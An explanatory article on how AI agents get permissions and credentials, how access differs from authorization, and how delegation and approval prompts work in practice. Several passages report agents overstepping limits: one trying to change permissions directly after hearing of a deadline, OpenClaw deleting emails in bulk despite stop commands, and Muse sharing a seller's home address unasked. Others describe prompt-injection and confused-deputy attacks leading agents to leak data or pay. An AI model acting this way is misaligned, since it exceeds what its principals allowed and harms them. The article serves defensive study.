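# AI agents' permissions and capabilities: what they show about a model's goals and authority, and who is responsible for their use

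## What is the difference between what an agent can do, what it may do and what it is trying to do?

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it take actions over many steps. The model alone only produces text, but with tools it can edit files, run programs, query databases and send email, so a mistake can change something outside the conversation. Other people and programs supply the tools, as well as the credentials and network access they need.

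What an agent can do depends on the model and its surroundings. What it may do depends on decisions by people entitled to make them. What it is trying to do is what its behaviour tends towards. Any one of these can easily be present without the others. If an agent emails a confidential file to an outsider, it was clearly able to, but we can't tell from the email alone whether anyone allowed it or whether the model's behaviour tended towards a leak.

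Security engineers have long distinguished ability from permission through principles such as least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its work needs. This principle is harder to apply to agents because they receive a goal and choose their own steps as they gather information, whereas a conventional program follows steps that a programmer fixed in advance. Permission for one path to the goal therefore does not necessarily cover another, as Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*.

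### One tool call from start to finish

Suppose a manager has an assistant with an email tool and types a request: send the summary of Tuesday's meeting to Alice, a contact at a partner firm. The application that runs the model, offers it tools and carries out the calls it requests is the host. Many hosts reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. With the message formats in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the call goes roughly like this:

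1. The host sends a `tools/list` request to the mail server. The reply holds an entry for each tool: a name such as `send_email`, a description in ordinary language, and a schema of the inputs (recipient, subject, body).
2. The host places those entries before the model, together with the manager's message.
3. The model writes a structured request that names the tool and fills in the inputs.
4. The host forwards the request as a `tools/call`, with a credential that identifies the account. The server checks the credential and sends the mail.
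5. The server returns a result, typically a line of text such as "Message sent". The host adds it to the conversation and the model continues from there.

According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model receives only the tool's schema and the result, not the code behind the tool. OpenAI's *function calling* guide describes the same loop, in which the application runs the code. Anthropic's own servers run some tools, such as web search, but the form of the exchange is the same.

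The host or the tool server normally holds the credential, not the model. It gets there through configuration and delegation (passing part of one's authority to another person or agent). But an agent that can run shell commands may find a password in a file, and the model can then copy that password into its next request.

The survey *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines a tool invocation broadly enough to include any request through a model that makes an outside system read, transmit or compute something. Reading therefore needs permission as much as writing does, and an agent that searches the manager's inbox needs somebody to have allowed the search.

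The Model Context Protocol (MCP) leaves much of the decision about what an agent may do to whoever builds the host. Its *Architecture* (2026) makes the host responsible for enforcing security policy and handling the user's authorization decisions. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, but it does not prescribe how the host should ask.

### Ability, access, permission, authorization, authority and goal

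| Term | Meaning | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What a model can do with suitable tools and information | Writing a sound summary and a well-formed request to send it |
| Access | What the runtime will in fact let the agent reach or change, whether or not anyone intended it | The mail server accepts its messages to any address |
| Permission | A recorded rule, setting or credential by which a system allows an operation | An account setting that allows sending mail |
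| Authorization | A decision, by someone entitled to make it, that the agent may do a thing for a purpose | The manager's decision that this summary should go to Alice |
| Authority | The range of resources and effects that a person or agent is entitled to use or bring about | The manager may share project papers with the partner firm, but not payroll records |
| Goal | An outcome that a model's behaviour keeps tending towards when its circumstances change | Getting the summary to Alice, by another route if the first one fails |

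The runtime is the machine, network and files in which the agent runs. The manager and the manager's employer are the assistant's principals, the people or organisations it acts for. (Security papers often use "principal" more widely, for any party that holds authority, including an agent.) The employer is also the deployer, since it put the assistant to use and configured its access. The scope of a task or grant is the set of systems, actions, purposes and times it covers.

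Claims about what an agent can do are hypothetical. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical account on which a system can do something if and only if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the AI safety organisation Apollo Research similarly takes ability to mean behaviour under ideal conditions. It distinguishes ability from "affordances", the resources and opportunities an environment provides. In Apollo's example, a model may be able to use email but send nothing because nobody has connected it to an email system.

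The usage of "permission" and "authorization" is less settled. The *Playbook* treats them as the same thing, defining permissions as a set of authorizations. Zhou and Zhang separate them. A permission is a unit of policy that stands for one allowed operation, while an authorization, or grant, passes part of a user's authority to the agent under stated conditions. They also use "approval" for a person's explicit confirmation of a sensitive step. They write, "Tool availability shows what can be invoked, while authorization governs what is allowed." The distinction between permission and authorization is worth keeping because a setting can stay in place after the decision behind it has lapsed, or exist without anyone having made a decision.

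Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, makes a similar distinction by comparing the agent to an employee. An employee may be capable of an action and formally cleared for it, but still hold back because the circumstances are wrong. Shajari doubts that organisations can count on agents for that kind of restraint. In the paper's trading example, a severe market disruption undermines the case for letting an agent trade alone, although its model, tools and credentials are the same as the day before. The credentials stay valid after the reasons for issuing them have gone. Shajari proposes that the agent's authority should shrink automatically at that point, but the prototype covers only a simulated trading setting.

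A goal here means a pattern in behaviour and implies nothing about consciousness. It is narrower than what researchers call a propensity, which *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses to mean any systematic tendency, such as flattery. The paper notes that more ability helps performance, whereas a propensity can do damage by being too strong or too weak. An assistant that tends to write long emails has a propensity. To find out whether it has a goal, one would have to change the circumstances, for example by closing the mail account, and see whether its behaviour still moves towards the same outcome.

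### Four ways in which they come apart

**An agent can have the ability to act but not the permission.** The employer has set the mail account to drafts only. The model writes a good summary and a valid request, but the server rejects the request and returns an error message as text. In a similar case in the *Playbook*, a system can reach a social media site and read posts but lacks permission to publish. Such a restriction works only if it covers every route to the same result, and often it does not. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) measured 13 configurations of three coding agents and found that the nominal settings did not consistently match what each system could bring about.

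An agent can have permission to take an action without being authorized to take it for a particular purpose. Zhou and Zhang describe a case almost identical to the manager's request. The user authorizes sending one summary to one recipient, Alice, and the written policy records both limits correctly. But the credential the system issues gives general permission to send mail, so the mail service can check it without error and still deliver the summary to Bob. To prevent this, Zhou and Zhang require that the approved policy allow every effect that the credentials and checks let through. Delivery to Bob violates this condition even though the credential is genuine.

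The request to Bob would also pass a check of its form. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes a call that fits the tool's schema from one that is allowable for the task, purpose and destination, and the tool list shows only the schema. A request in one of the manager's files to send Bob a copy would not authorize the call either. In Zhou and Zhang's account, a trusted directory can supply evidence about which address is Alice's, because the grant already covers that choice. Adding a recipient would widen the grant, which a document has no authority to do.

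**Authorized but lacking access.** The manager has approved the email, but the account's password expired overnight. The agent has a legitimate task and no legitimate way to finish it. Other ways may be available, such as a colleague's login, a personal webmail account or an outside file-sharing service, but approval of the email does not authorize all of them. Zhou and Zhang say that, from the plans that would do the job well enough, the agent should choose a plan π for which A(π) ⊆ G, where A(π) is the set of permissions the plan needs and G is the set available under the current grant. If the search finds no such plan, the system can propose a wider grant, negotiate a smaller result or ask for clarification. By the same reasoning, the summary's arrival does not show that the agent stayed within its authority when sending it.

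An agent can cause harm without having a harmful goal. If the directory lists two people called Alice, the model may pick the wrong one and send a confidential summary to a competitor. If the mail server accepts the message but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may send everything again. A duplicate email is a nuisance, but Zhou and Zhang observe that retrying a purchase after a timeout can buy a second item when the user wanted one. In each case the behaviour tended towards the outcome the manager or buyer had asked for. If an attacker planted the line about copying Bob, the harmful aim was the attacker's.

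None of these is overreach, which occurs when an agent knowingly goes beyond the intended scope of its task. Identifying overreach requires some evidence of what the model had registered about its limits, and the sent-mail folder contains none. A model can also have the reverse combination, a harmful goal and no access, and its record will then show no harmful actions.

### Three meanings of "capability"

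The word "capability" runs through this literature in at least three senses. In AI research it usually means a model's ability.

In computer security, a capability is an unforgeable token that refers to an object and gives whoever holds it specific rights to use that object. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed the idea in 1966. The descriptor that an operating system gives a program after opening a file is a capability. The file's path name is not, because anyone can type it and the system must still check whether they may open the file. The difference between this sense of "capability" and ordinary ability matters for agents because holding such a token gives an agent permission, while being able to do something does not.

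In the protocol sense, a capability is a feature that a host's client and a tool server declare to each other. A server that offers tools must declare the `tools` capability. The July 2026 version removed the opening handshake, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement. Each request now carries the client's capabilities, and a client that wants the server's list in advance can make a discovery call. A server's declaration establishes which messages it can handle, but gives no one permission to do anything. Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that even the server's name is self-reported and unfit for security decisions. The specification's page on tools uses "capability" in two senses. It opens with the `tools` capability and later cautions server builders that a handle "is a name, not a capability", which is the security sense.

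Some governance work combines ability and access in the term "capabilities". *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) counts as capabilities the actions that a system can carry out with the tools it has access to. This is practical for listing risks, but it obscures a difference in remedies, because limiting an ability requires changing the model, while limiting access may only require removing a tool.

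From here on, "ability" means what a model can do, "capability token" means the security object and "declared feature" means the protocol entry. "Capability" on its own appears only in titles and quotations, where it means ability unless otherwise noted.

### Causing, answering, blame and liability

If the summary reaches a competitor, people will ask who was responsible, and they may mean different things by "responsible". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four senses of the word, following the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart.

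Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it is one of the causes, even if it isn't the main one. One suggested test is whether it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that were together enough to produce the outcome. The model's request, the general mail credential and the misleading directory entry all meet this test. Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as an administrator's duty to limit what each credential allows.

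Moral responsibility includes both answerability and blame. A person is answerable for an outcome, meaning others can fairly ask them for reasons, if they helped cause it, could have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen it. They are to blame only if they also failed to meet a moral duty or an expected standard of care. An administrator who issued the broad credential because the mail system offered no narrower one, and who warned the staff about it, may be answerable without being to blame.

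In common-law countries, the most common route to legal liability is negligence, which requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty, and resulting harm of a kind the duty covers. Porter and colleagues list causation as a necessary condition of liability in general, which is a little too strong. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that the law can hold people vicariously responsible for harm they did nothing to cause, as when an employer is liable for an employee's wrong.

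Porter and colleagues assume that an AI system can be a cause and can have tasks, but cannot bear moral or legal responsibility because, they say, it cannot choose to act otherwise. They report that no legal system treats AI systems as persons. Their moral claim is a philosophical position, which they describe as the dominant one, and it depends on a view of choice that a reader need not accept. Whether or not one accepts it, showing that the model caused the leak does not settle who should answer for it, who deserves blame or who pays.

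### Two inferences

Much of the confusion about agents comes from two mistaken inferences. The first is inferring authorization from access, such as assuming that somebody meant the agent to use a mailbox because it could reach it. A model can make this mistake when it finds a working password, and so can an investigator who reads the settings afterwards. The second is inferring a goal from an action, such as assuming that the agent was trying to leak a file because it sent the file to a competitor.

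It is sometimes right to infer authorization from access, or a goal from an action. Access is fairly good evidence of authorization if the deployer keeps each permission as narrow as the decision behind it. MCP can help with this because a server may list only the tools that the caller's credential covers, although the list still doesn't show what purpose the access was granted for. An action is better evidence of a goal when the behaviour persists after someone has reworded the instructions or closed off the easy route. The reliability of both inferences varies with the deployment and the model, so it has to be tested empirically.

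## How does an agent come to hold its permissions?

How strongly an agent's access suggests authorization varies between deployments, and depends in large part on how the agent got its credentials. The manager's email assistant could reach the mail server by at least five routes, and the server's log would record a different name for each.

### Five routes to the same mailbox

The quickest way for an agent to get permissions is to borrow the user's login. Either the manager signs in and the assistant works inside that session, or the manager starts the assistant on a laptop and it runs with all the rights of the manager's account. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, call this full delegation and equate it with impersonation. The log shows the manager's name whether the manager or the assistant sent the message. Tool servers that the manager installs on the laptop often get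 their rights the same way. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* advises hosts to warn users that such a server has the same privileges as the program that connects to it.

Alternatively, an administrator creates a shared service account, such as `mail-bot`, and stores its key where every assistant in the company can use it. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the mail server checks only for the key, so it can't distinguish the intended agent from anything else that has a copy, and it logs them all as `mail-bot`. In Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*, the product leader Vivek Vuppala imagines an employee who asks an assistant for access to a dashboard. If the assistant grants it through a shared administrator account, the grant looks legitimate, but there is no record of who requested or approved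 it.

A deployer can also give the agent its own identity. Microsoft recommends a dedicated account with a named human owner and a written purpose. The log then records the agent's name, and includes the employee's name only if the host passes it along. These permissions belong to the agent rather than to a task, so they tend to grow. Microsoft says teams commonly give an agent a broad "Reader" role, later want it to fix the problems it finds, and grant more write access than they intended.

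The fourth route is a token that limits what the agent may do and for how long. Such tokens usually come through OAuth, a standard that lets a user authorize an application without handing over a password. An extension called Token Exchange lets the token identify both the agent and the user it acts for, so the log can record both. Ordinary OAuth scopes such as `email.send` are too coarse to stop the summary from going to Bob, but another extension, Rich Authorization Requests, can name a single action on a single resource. Vuppala's design for Emily uses a record of this kind, which names the agent, her account, the dashboard and one permitted action (submitting one request for viewing access). The record expires if nobody uses it.

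Finally, an agent may find a credential within its reach, such as a password in a configuration file or a key in an environment variable. This is the only one of the five routes that doesn't require anyone to have decided anything about the agent. NHIMG, a site about the identities of software accounts, cites a count of 24,008 unique secrets exposed in MCP configuration files during 2025. That figure doesn't show how many agents used such a secret, but it suggests that finding one is not extremely rare. When an agent uses one, the log will record the name of the credential's owner, who may be a colleague who has never heard of the task.

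Real deployments mix these routes. Microsoft reports that teams often fail to decide whether an agent acts under its own identity, the user's, or a mix of both, and that investigations later stall on this question even when the logs are complete.

### What the Model Context Protocol checks

When an agent reaches its tools through MCP, how it gets its permissions depends partly on where the tool server runs. The host can start a server as a program on the same machine or contact a remote one over HTTP. According to Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), local servers should take credentials from their environment, while remote ones should follow an OAuth-based framework. A local server therefore tends to use whatever credentials are already in its environment, while a remote server can receive a token with limited permissions.

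Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of the opening handshake, so the server must reject any request that doesn't state the protocol version and the client's declared features. The server may not infer anything from earlier requests, even on the same connection. The protocol also treats credentials as part of each request, so accepting one call is no reason to accept the next.

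The Model Context Protocol (2026) authorization rules also require a server to check that a token was issued specifically for it. They forbid "token passthrough", in which a server accepts a token meant for another service and forwards it. One reason is that the receiving service's logs may show a different identity from that of the server that forwarded the request.

MCP offers much less assurance about what a tool does. A server can attach four hints to a tool, indicating whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether it is safe to repeat and whether it deals with the outside world. If the hints are missing, the client should assume the riskier answer for each. Even when they are present, the client must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because a server can label a tool read-only and delete your files anyway, according to a post on annotations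 by Model Context Protocol (2026). According to the same post, most clients treat installation as the sign of trust, so a user who adds a tool to try it out has, in effect, vouched for its description.

### Inherited and restricted permissions

Suppose the manager asks the assistant to transcribe a recording of Tuesday's meeting, write a summary using the project files and a contract that the legal department keeps, and email it to Alice. Let *U* be the set of rights the manager has, *G* the set in the task grant, and *P* the set that company policy lets any agent use.

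Under inheritance, the agent gets all of the user's permissions, so its effective permission set is *E* = *U*. Under restriction, it gets only the permissions that are in all three sets, so *E* = *U* ∩ *G* ∩ *P*.

| Right | Manager (*U*) | Task grant (*G*) | Policy (*P*) | Inherited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read project files | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Email Alice | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
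| Edit project files | yes | no | yes | yes | no |
| Read payroll records | yes | no | no | yes | no |
| Upload recordings to an outside transcription service | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Read the legal department's files | no | yes | yes | no | no |

Under inheritance, the assistant has five rights, including access to payroll records that have nothing to do with the meeting. Restriction leaves it with two, and it loses the transcription service because the company doesn't let agents send recordings out. It can't open the contract under either rule because the manager doesn't have that right to pass on. The assistant can't finish the job as asked, so it has to report this or somebody has to transcribe the recording by hand.

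Zhou and Zhang include the restriction rule in their definition of a grant, which organizational policy limits. Ibrahim and Li compute a similar intersection each time an agent makes a request. In their example, Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, the agent has a session in the engineering department's scope, and Bob is allowed to view a folder in that scope. The agent can then view the folder too. When the hour ends, or somebody removes the session from the scope, the intersection is empty and access stops, whereas a conventional token carries the same permissions until it expires.

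Inheritance is attractive because it needs no new policy, and the controls a company already has on its staff carry over to their assistants. Ibrahim and Li themselves list the reuse of existing access rules as a requirement. But inheritance makes access poor evidence of authorization, since the assistant received the payroll right without anyone considering whether an assistant should have it. A shared service account can be worse because its rights bear no fixed relation to *U*, so it might open the legal department's files for a manager who isn't allowed to see them.

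### Passing rights to a sub-agent

Agents often hand parts of a task to other agents. Under the restriction rule, each one should get the intersection of what its parent holds and what its own role allows. Say the assistant passes the formatting to a sub-agent whose role covers reading and editing project files:

- Manager: five rights.
- Assistant: {read project files, email Alice}.
- Formatter: {read project files, email Alice} ∩ {read project files, edit project files} = {read project files}.
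- A delivery agent that the formatter calls, whose role is {email Alice}: {read project files} ∩ {email Alice} = ∅.

The formatter can't edit, although its role would normally allow it, because the assistant had no edit permission to give it. The delivery agent gets no permissions. For a delivery agent to send the summary, the assistant itself would have to call that agent.

*Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) states that if each child's rights are a subset of its parent's, then by induction a chain of *k* agents satisfies *C*ₖ ⊆ *C*ₖ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *C*₁, where *C*ᵢ is the set of rights held by the *i*th agent. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves a stronger version that includes a budget for damage. Each resource gets a number for how much harm its misuse could do, and each agent has a ceiling. A child inherits the amount its parent has already used and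 can't raise the ceiling, so neither the resources in scope nor the remaining budget can grow. If an attacker takes over an agent three steps down, the losses can't exceed what that agent's resources and remaining budget allowed.

A parent agent that hands over all its permissions still meets the subset condition, because a set is a subset of itself. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) therefore recommends a stricter rule, under which an agent that sub-delegates passes on only the resources the sub-task requires. Applying this rule takes a judgement about what the sub-task needs, which can't be made by comparing the two sets of permissions.

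*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) describes what a working grant might contain: a capability token tied to a holder, a purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the permitted operations and destinations, the number of further delegations allowed and a mark for revocation. In the paper's example, one agent may summarize a confidential contract and send results to the user or to internal systems. It creates a formatter with a narrower purpose, fewer operations and the user as its only destination. If the request for the formatter's grant adds an outside web address, a monitor rejects it before the formatter has done anything. The number of allowed delegations must fall at every step, so the chain can't go on indefinitely.

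Revocation also has to apply to permissions passed down the chain, though no scheme can take back information a sub-agent has already read. In *DelegateGuard*, cancelling a grant cancels every grant derived from it, since a queued worker may start after the user has called off the task. Zhou and Zhang describe another system, VERA, in which a shared agent keeps its access as long as at least one independent path of authorization remains valid. This suits an agent with several users, but makes it harder for any one of them to be sure they have stopped it.

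These are mostly research prototypes. Muruaga notes that Token Exchange can record a chain of acting parties but doesn't narrow the rights at each step. *Authorization Architectures* describes how a chain typically goes wrong. The first agent summarizes the user's task, and the sub-agent receives only part of that summary. The sub-agent then calls a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user, so the call is authentic but nobody can connect it to anything the user said.

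### Rights that are harmless one at a time

The intersection rule applies to each right separately. Reading a private file discloses nothing to outsiders, and sending mail discloses only what the sender already has, but an agent that can do both can mail the file to someone outside the company. If Eff(*A*) is the set of effects an agent can produce with rights *A*, then Eff({read, send}) includes a leak that is in neither Eff({read}) nor Eff({send}).

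The programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" combines access to private data, a way to communicate with the outside, and exposure to text from strangers. With all three, a stranger's text can direct the agent to read the data and send it. The Model Context Protocol post cites a demonstration that used a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code on the user's machine. The builder of a calendar server can't know how dangerous it will be, because users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session. Private information can also leak without a message. *Authorization Architectures* observes that an assistant with access to someone's calendar, location, email and contacts may work out a relationship that none of those sources reveals by itself.

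Muruaga proposes listing prohibited combinations of actions and checking each new request against everything the session has done so far. When an agent delegates, the sub-agent may take only actions permitted to both agents, and it is bound by the prohibited combinations of both. Muruaga tested this on AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two collections of prompt-injection attacks, in which hostile instructions sit inside text that the agent reads. To keep the model's own resistance from affecting the results, the test inserted the attacker's tool call directly into the run after the first legitimate call. The rate of successful leaks fell from 75–100% to zero in all four AgentDojo domains, and the system blocked all 544 data-stealing cases in InjecAgent.

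Those are strong results for leaks, but the guarantee covers only combinations that someone has listed. The rules also apply to types of action, and the manager's ordinary request is a read followed by an outside email, so a rule against that pair would stop the assistant from doing its job. A useful rule has to separate meeting notes from payroll records, or Alice from a stranger, and someone has to write each of those distinctions into the policy. Muruaga's system lowered utility by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in the other across 949 pairs of AgentDojo tasks and attacks.

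### Ambient authority and the confused deputy

A program has ambient authority when it can request an operation on an object without specifying which of its permissions it is using. The system allows the request if any of the program's permissions covers it. Most programs on Unix and Windows work this way, with the full authority of the user who started them.

The classic account of the danger is Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which tells a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler kept statistics about how people used the programming language in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. The same directory held the company's billing records, in a file called BILL. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named BILL. The compiler passed that name to the operating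 system. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own licence and the rights of whoever ran it, and no way to specify which one to use. The output code was correct until someone added the licence. Tymshare tried a new system call that let the compiler select one of the two authorities, but some applications needed more than two.

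The restriction rule would not have been enough either. Limiting the compiler to the rights it shared with the user would have protected the billing information, but it would also have stopped the compiler from keeping its statistics, because ordinary users weren't supposed to write to the statistics file. An agent has the same problem if it must write to a company record that its user may not edit.

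Hardy's solution was the capability token. The compiler holds one token for the statistics file, and the user hands it another for the output file. A user who has no token for the billing file can't get the compiler to write to it by typing its name, BILL. Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* that capability systems differ fundamentally from ordinary permission systems, not just in notation.

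An agent that reads untrusted text is a deputy in Hardy's sense. Its authority comes from its user and deployer, but it acts partly on text that neither of them wrote. In an example from *Authorization Architectures*, a user authorizes an agent to summarize the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text asking for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but drops the read-only limit. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. It can verify who called but cannot detect that a stranger's email prompted the call.

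The agent is more vulnerable than the compiler in one respect. The compiler received the user's file name in a separate slot, so a programmer could at least see where it came from. A language model receives the user's request, the tool descriptions and the stranger's email as one run of text, and it can't reliably tell the user's instructions from planted ones. Its choices are also probabilistic, so an email that fails once may work on another attempt.

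The software around an agent can be a confused deputy as well. Some Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers act as go-betweens for an outside service and use a single identity there for all their clients. When a user consents once, the outside service may store a cookie recording that consent. An attacker can then register a new client with the go-between and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the outside service finds the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the attacker receives the go-between's authorization code. MCP requires such servers to obtain consent separately for each client.

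### Least privilege when nobody knows the steps

Tran-Truong and colleagues tested capability tokens against this sort of manipulation in five office workflows. In 45 attacks, they planted hostile instructions in tool output, shared memory or messages between agents. One open model proposed the attacker's action in 42 of the attacks, and another did in 44. The monitor, which runs outside the model, blocked every attack. In a further study of 90 longer conversations, the leak rate fell from 0.844 to 0.20, and the agents still completed all their tasks.

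The models therefore provided almost no defence, and the tokens provided a good but incomplete one. The paper also proves a limit on what tokens can do. A monitor that ignores the content and quantity of what an agent sends cannot prevent a leak to a destination that is both authorized and visible to outsiders. For example, the manager's assistant is allowed to email Alice. If a planted instruction causes it to paste a confidential clause into the summary, every check on holder, purpose, operation and destination will pass. Catching the leak requires examining the message itself.

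A token also gives little protection if the original grant was too broad. One that covers all of "the email service" carries much the same risk as an ordinary password. *Authorization Architectures* therefore applies least privilege at several levels. It limits which tools the agent can see, whether it can use a tool at the current step, what arguments it may supply, how much data comes back, and what a sub-agent receives. Vuppala's team saw the need for such limits when a tester mentioned to an agent that a dashboard's owner was away and a deadline was near. The agent skipped the access request it was supposed to file and tried to change the permission directly, though nobody had told it to. In the design Vuppala now recommends, a separate service holds the credential for changing permissions, and the agent never sees it. The application refuses the call whether it was prompted by a deadline,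 a misleading document or the agent's own reasoning.

The main objection to this is that nobody can list the rights an open-ended task will need. An agent told to "triage these tickets" may discover only halfway through that it needs a certain log file. Zhou and Zhang count this among the basic difficulties of the field, since an agent's plan is often incomplete when someone delegates authority to it. If people grant an agent too few rights, it gets stuck, and those who tire of this give it administrator rights.

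I think the objection defeats any attempt to write out the steps in advance, but restriction only needs a boundary. Ibrahim and Li agree that listing every operation is infeasible and limit the resources instead, so an agent might read anything in the engineering folder, in any order, and nothing in payroll. Reading within such a boundary can be fairly free, while sending, deleting and paying can stay tightly limited because these actions are fewer and harder to undo.

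Sometimes an agent does need access outside the boundary. Microsoft suggests keeping the agent's standing role small, expanding it for a particular workflow, and automatically reversing the change afterwards, because temporary access without an expiry becomes permanent. Software can approve some of these increases by rule. A person has to decide on the rest in the middle of other work, and this protects the company only if that person understands what they are approving.

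## Do people understand what they have permitted an agent to do?

People often understand only part of what they have permitted an agent to do. A user may know that an assistant can send messages and still be surprised by what it uses those messages to arrange. How surprised they are depends partly on how they gave permission.

### Four ways to say yes

The manager has four common ways to let the email assistant send mail. The host can ask before each message. The manager can choose a standing setting such as "always allow", after which the host no longer asks. The manager can write a rule into the request, such as "don't email anyone outside the partner firm". Or the host can pass each decision to an automatic reviewer, usually a second model that judges whether the proposed action is acceptable.

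| Form of permission | Who or what judges each action | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for each action | The user, at the time | A program, which waits for the answer |
| Standing setting | The user, once and in advance | A program, which lets matching calls through |
| Written rule in the prompt | The model, as it works | Only the model's compliance, unless other software turns the rule into a check |
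| Automatic approval | A second model | A program carries out the verdict, but the verdict is a model's judgement |

Written rules are the weakest of these. In *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, Huang (2026) describes a researcher at Meta who gave an agent called OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to take no action until she said so. The agent's memory system dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages in bulk. She sent stop commands from her phone, but it kept going until she terminated the process.

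### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Better designs exist on paper. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 research systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions, and then tried out five commercial agents. Their taxonomy follows a permission through three stages:

1. **Specification.** The user picks from fixed options, writes a rule in ordinary language, labels data as private or public, or even writes code. Some systems ask for nothing.
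2. **Derivation.** The system turns this into an internal policy. It may use the user's choice exactly, translate it by a fixed procedure, have a model translate it, or have a model predict a policy from the request.
3. **Enforcement.** Fixed code, the user, or another model checks each action. In the weakest case the system just relies on the agent to comply.

A permission can go wrong at any stage. If a model translates the manager's "partner firm" into a list of addresses and includes a wrong one, strictly enforcing the list will still permit the wrong address.

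The 21 research systems were designed with three main aims: little work for the user (12 systems), policies with a formal grounding (11), and enforcement that gives the same result every time (12). None fully achieves all three. Only six clearly let users change or revoke a permission later, and most of the commercial agents handle this better.

The commercial agents did worse on nearly everything else. Michael and Roesner tested them in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended either to ask constantly or to decide without much explanation. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that came under a permission setting, and users could not grant it in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had an automatic reviewer that users could switch on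 or off, but only for all tools at once.

The Claude chatbot offered three permission settings, "Always allow", "Blocked" and "Needs approval". With "Needs approval" selected, it sometimes created an email draft without asking, and the browser's log showed the request marked as needing no approval. The researchers reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. Creating a draft is fairly harmless, but a user who had read the setting correctly would still have been wrong about what it did, and could have stopped the behaviour only by revoking access to the tool.

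These products change quickly, so some of the details may already be out of date.

### How practitioners decide

Software practitioners ought to understand agents' permission settings better than most people. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and used the results to design a survey. The survey drew 115 usable responses, and 107 of those respondents answered the questions about permissions.

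In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents were doing, but almost half of the interviewees described partial understanding or none. Several could follow the output but not how the agent chose its steps, when it decided to ask, or where their data went. People mostly learn what an agent does by reviewing its work afterward. In the survey, 73.9% manually reviewed its changes and 67.0% checked its logs or displayed reasoning. These checks help people decide what to permit next, but they happen after the agent has used the permission it was given for the work under review.

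When an agent requests permission, people rely on rules of thumb. Almost all respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and about four in five were more willing if the agent worked in an isolated environment or within clear limits. Respondents were warier of deletion and of requests that didn't fit the task. Many would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or root access (56.1%), which gives full control of a machine.

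These rules are sensible, but they depend on people reading the requests. Only 47.7% of respondents said they read requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skimmed them, 20.6% said they approved them by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee was concerned about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing similar requests repeatedly. Another said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of a faster tool.

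These findings are all self-reported, and people probably overstate how carefully they read. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional contacts and online communities, so the sample may also have a larger share of people with strong views about permissions than the profession as a whole.

### How often people approve

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of its permission prompts, according to the consumer technology site Techlicious. Anthropic says this leads to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

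To measure how attentive users are, we need to know how often they approve requests they should refuse. The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove inattention, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were reasonable.

An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarize, comes closer to this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Each person either decided whether to approve each action, left approval to a model, or wrote policies in advance about which consequences to allow. The policies people wrote blocked fewer actions that went beyond the task than either alternative did, and a human had explicitly approved most of these excessive actions when they came up. People who could set standing rules mostly chose "ask", which left them to make the decision when they were busiest.

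There is less evidence on how many users switch the prompts off. In the survey, 40.2% of respondents sometimes let an agent run with little active monitoring, though they could do so with prompts on or off. Another 22.4% refused blanket permission and wanted the agent to ask each time.

### The keyboard sale

A Facebook Marketplace sale in September 2026 went wrong because of a standing permission. Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, had let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle his listings. According to the Los Angeles Times' *He let Meta’s AI agent sell a keyboard* (2026), Muse, without Robb's knowledge, accepted an offer for a keyboard, gave the buyer Robb's home address and agreed to a pickup.

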